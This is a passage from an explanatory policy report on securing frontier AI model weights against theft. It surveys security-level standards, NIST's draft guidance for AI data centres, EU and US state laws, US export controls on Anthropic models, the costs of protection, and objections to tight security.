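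Anthropic's ASL-3 controls are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, but not states, which helps to explain why they cover fewer than the 38 attack vectors in RAND's 2024 study. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, which also covers more capable insiders.

In the SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues set a later target. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaves out most of the ordinary controls that SL5 also needs. Later versions will add these by comparing the standard with Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for secret data in the cloud.

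The draft's acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, which suggests that it reflects real operating problems. The draft does not commit their employers, and according to the acknowledgements, those listed do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

Both sets of controls adapt SP 800-53, so a company that already follows it for government contracts can see what it would have to add. But neither covers SL4, the level that Anthropic recommends for the industry and Google DeepMind recommends for automated AI research. A developer aiming for SL4 can work from RAND's shorter 2024 benchmark.

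### NIST's draft for AI data centres

The US government has begun writing its own guidance. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST published a first draft, SP 800-239, a year later. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), as the draft is titled, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has guidance. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.

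Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment into four zones:

- the computing zone, with the AI chips
- the data storage zone
- the access zone, where users' requests and outside data come in
- the management zone, from which administrators run and monitor everything else.

They then list threats to these zones, several of which are easy to overlook. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It runs independently of the operating system and can change the software that starts the server. An attacker who controls it can bypass most security software and keep access after staff wipe the disks. Another threat is that one customer could read the previous customer's data on a shared AI chip if nobody clears its memory between jobs.

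The proposed remedies overlap with many of the measures RAND recommends. They include confidential computing, detailed logs and human approval for critical actions such as putting a model into service. Guo and Tomlinson also mention limiting the rate at which data enters and leaves some high-security sites. But the draft describes these measures only in general terms, without numbered controls or attacker classes, so developers could not use it to show that they had reached a particular security level.

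It is also too optimistic about "zero trust", the principle that a system should check every user, device and request instead of trusting anything inside its network. Guo and Tomlinson write that this prevents an attacker from stealing the model even after compromising one component. That may be true of most components, but an attacker who compromises a server that holds readable weights in its memory could steal them.

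The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related project. A developer could therefore follow the draft in full and still have no guards at the building that houses its servers.

Compliance is voluntary for private companies, but it may become mandatory. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, became requirements for government contractors. Since large AI developers want government business, a purchasing rule could affect them sooner than a new law would.

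### The law in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information and documents, evaluate a model, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

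A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Under its safety and security chapter, each company states which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include outsiders without state backing and insiders. The code also sets objectives for weights that the developer has not published:

- keep a register of every place that stores them
- encrypt them in storage and in transit
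- decrypt them only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep them
- use confidential computing where appropriate.

The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirement another way. The security commitment exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from them. Each signatory chooses its own security goal, so two companies with similar models can comply with very different levels of protection.

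California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders and outsiders. It does not set a minimum standard. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered an intelligence service had stolen its weights might therefore not have to report it under this provision.

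New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a law that goes further, with regular risk reports and independent evaluators. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition of a critical safety incident that includes any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. That would close the gap in California's rule, although a developer can only report thefts it has noticed.

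### Export controls on weights and on access

The United States has also tried to control where weights go. In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best open model. Exceptions allowed many transfers to companies based in close allies, and authorisations for large data centres abroad came with security requirements.

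In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The licence requirement would have helped prevent theft mainly by keeping developers from putting copies of the weights in poorly protected places, since thieves themselves would have ignored it.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The export-control directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

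The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. It shut off both models for everyone on 12 June rather than sort its customers by nationality.

The Commerce Department removed these controls on 30 June, after Anthropic accepted several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

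The directive restricted who could use the models, whereas the 2025 rule restricted where a company could send the weights. A long restriction on who can use the models could disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers as much as the strictest rules on access to weights. The directive also showed that the government can obtain security commitments from a developer without a new law, by blocking the developer's best product until the developer agrees.

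### What protection costs

Most published estimates are about time rather than money. RAND estimates six to twelve months for SL3, which is short enough for a company to finish while a model is still valuable. The SL5 Task Force's six-month estimate excludes the years a developer must first spend preparing buildings, chips and staff.

No frontier developer has published a budget for protecting its weights, and nobody has published a measurement of how much research output is lost by working on an isolated network. The measurements of confidential computing cover only how much it slows a model, which is usually a few per cent if the model fits in a chip's memory. Anthropic's productivity tests could show how much isolation reduces research output, but its October update included no results. Its decision in May to move staff from isolation to general hardening shows that security projects compete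 with one another as well as with research.

A rough calculation shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose a theft would wipe out a developer's whole lead over its nearest rival. Isolation then preserves more of the lead than it costs if

**share of research output lost × 12 months < reduction in yearly theft risk × lead in months**

If the developer has a six-month lead and isolation cuts the yearly risk of theft from 50 to 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 months, so the developer could accept losing up to 20 per cent of its research output. With a three-month lead, it could accept losing only 10 per cent. The risks in this example are invented, and the calculation leaves out both the money spent and the harm a thief could do with the model. Most of that harm would fall on other people, so a company that considers only its own lead will buy less security than society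 would want.

### The case for government help

That mismatch is one argument for public money or public rules. Another is that companies would find it hard to provide some of what SL5 needs. Governments can investigate applicants using secret records, warn a laboratory about an operation against it, and use counter-intelligence powers that no company has. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, information sharing and new legal authority as ways to arrange this.

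The SL5 Task Force began in 2025 as a "multistakeholder sprint", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It brought together laboratories, chip companies, data-centre operators and national-security officials to find gaps, build prototypes and propose joint research with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It aims to make SL5 an option that a laboratory could activate within three to six months, rather than impose it now.

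The institute warns that, on the present path, SL5 will probably come after AI has automated AI research. The published dates support this, since Anthropic thinks such automation is plausible as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the Task Force's target. To close that gap, government help would have to shorten the slowest steps, such as chip design and construction. State vetting alone would not be enough.

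Help with security can also range from voluntary partnerships to enforced standards. A voluntary partnership is quicker to start but leaves out the companies that most need it. Enforced standards bind every developer at once, but the enforcement has to work in practice. RAND studied how sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care get companies to follow security standards, and identified four elements critical to compliance, including leadership.

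### Objections and replies

Safety researchers worry that strict isolation would slow their work. The SL5 standard's rule on signed code would delay interpretability research in particular. Supporters of isolation reply that researchers can do much of this work on older or smaller models outside the enclave. Those models are useful for developing methods, but dangerous behaviour may appear only in the newest model. A developer would therefore need to reserve time and staff inside the enclave for safety work, because projects that earn money would otherwise probably take priority.

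Tighter security also leaves fewer people able to check what a company is doing. Anthropic used to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees, partly because some of the information is too sensitive for a growing company to circulate widely. The others receive a minimally redacted version.

Outsiders can still examine a protected model if the developer gives them access. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access, and it plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this. IANA's ceremonies are a useful precedent because anyone can inspect the procedure without seeing the key. But an AI developer, unlike IANA, has a commercial reason to hide how it works, and can cite security to avoid embarrassment.

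The objection that tight security concentrates power is harder to answer. A model that only a few dozen people can reach gives them an advantage over everyone else, and a partnership with the state adds officials to the group. The June directive showed how quickly a government can restrict a model for reasons that the company disputes. Weak security also distributes power unevenly, because it favours whoever is best at stealing weights. Rules that require several approvals can also restrain executives, which is why Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover misuse by a company's own chief executive. These rules work less well if the executives and the government want the same thing, and the main remaining protection would then be an approver or evaluator who answers to neither.

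The last objection is that a developer that slows down for security may lose to one that does not. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not promising to reach SL4 on its own, and Google DeepMind has argued that one company's security has much less value to society if others do not match it. The reply is that securing weights, unlike most safety measures, also protects the company's own lead. The strength of this reply depends on how much the security slows the company's work, which nobody has published. Securing one company's weights also does not stop a state from stealing a similar model from a careless rival. A single company therefore has good reason to reach SL3 by itself, but the case for SL4 and SL5 is much stronger if a rule or agreement covers all the leading developers, including those in other countries.
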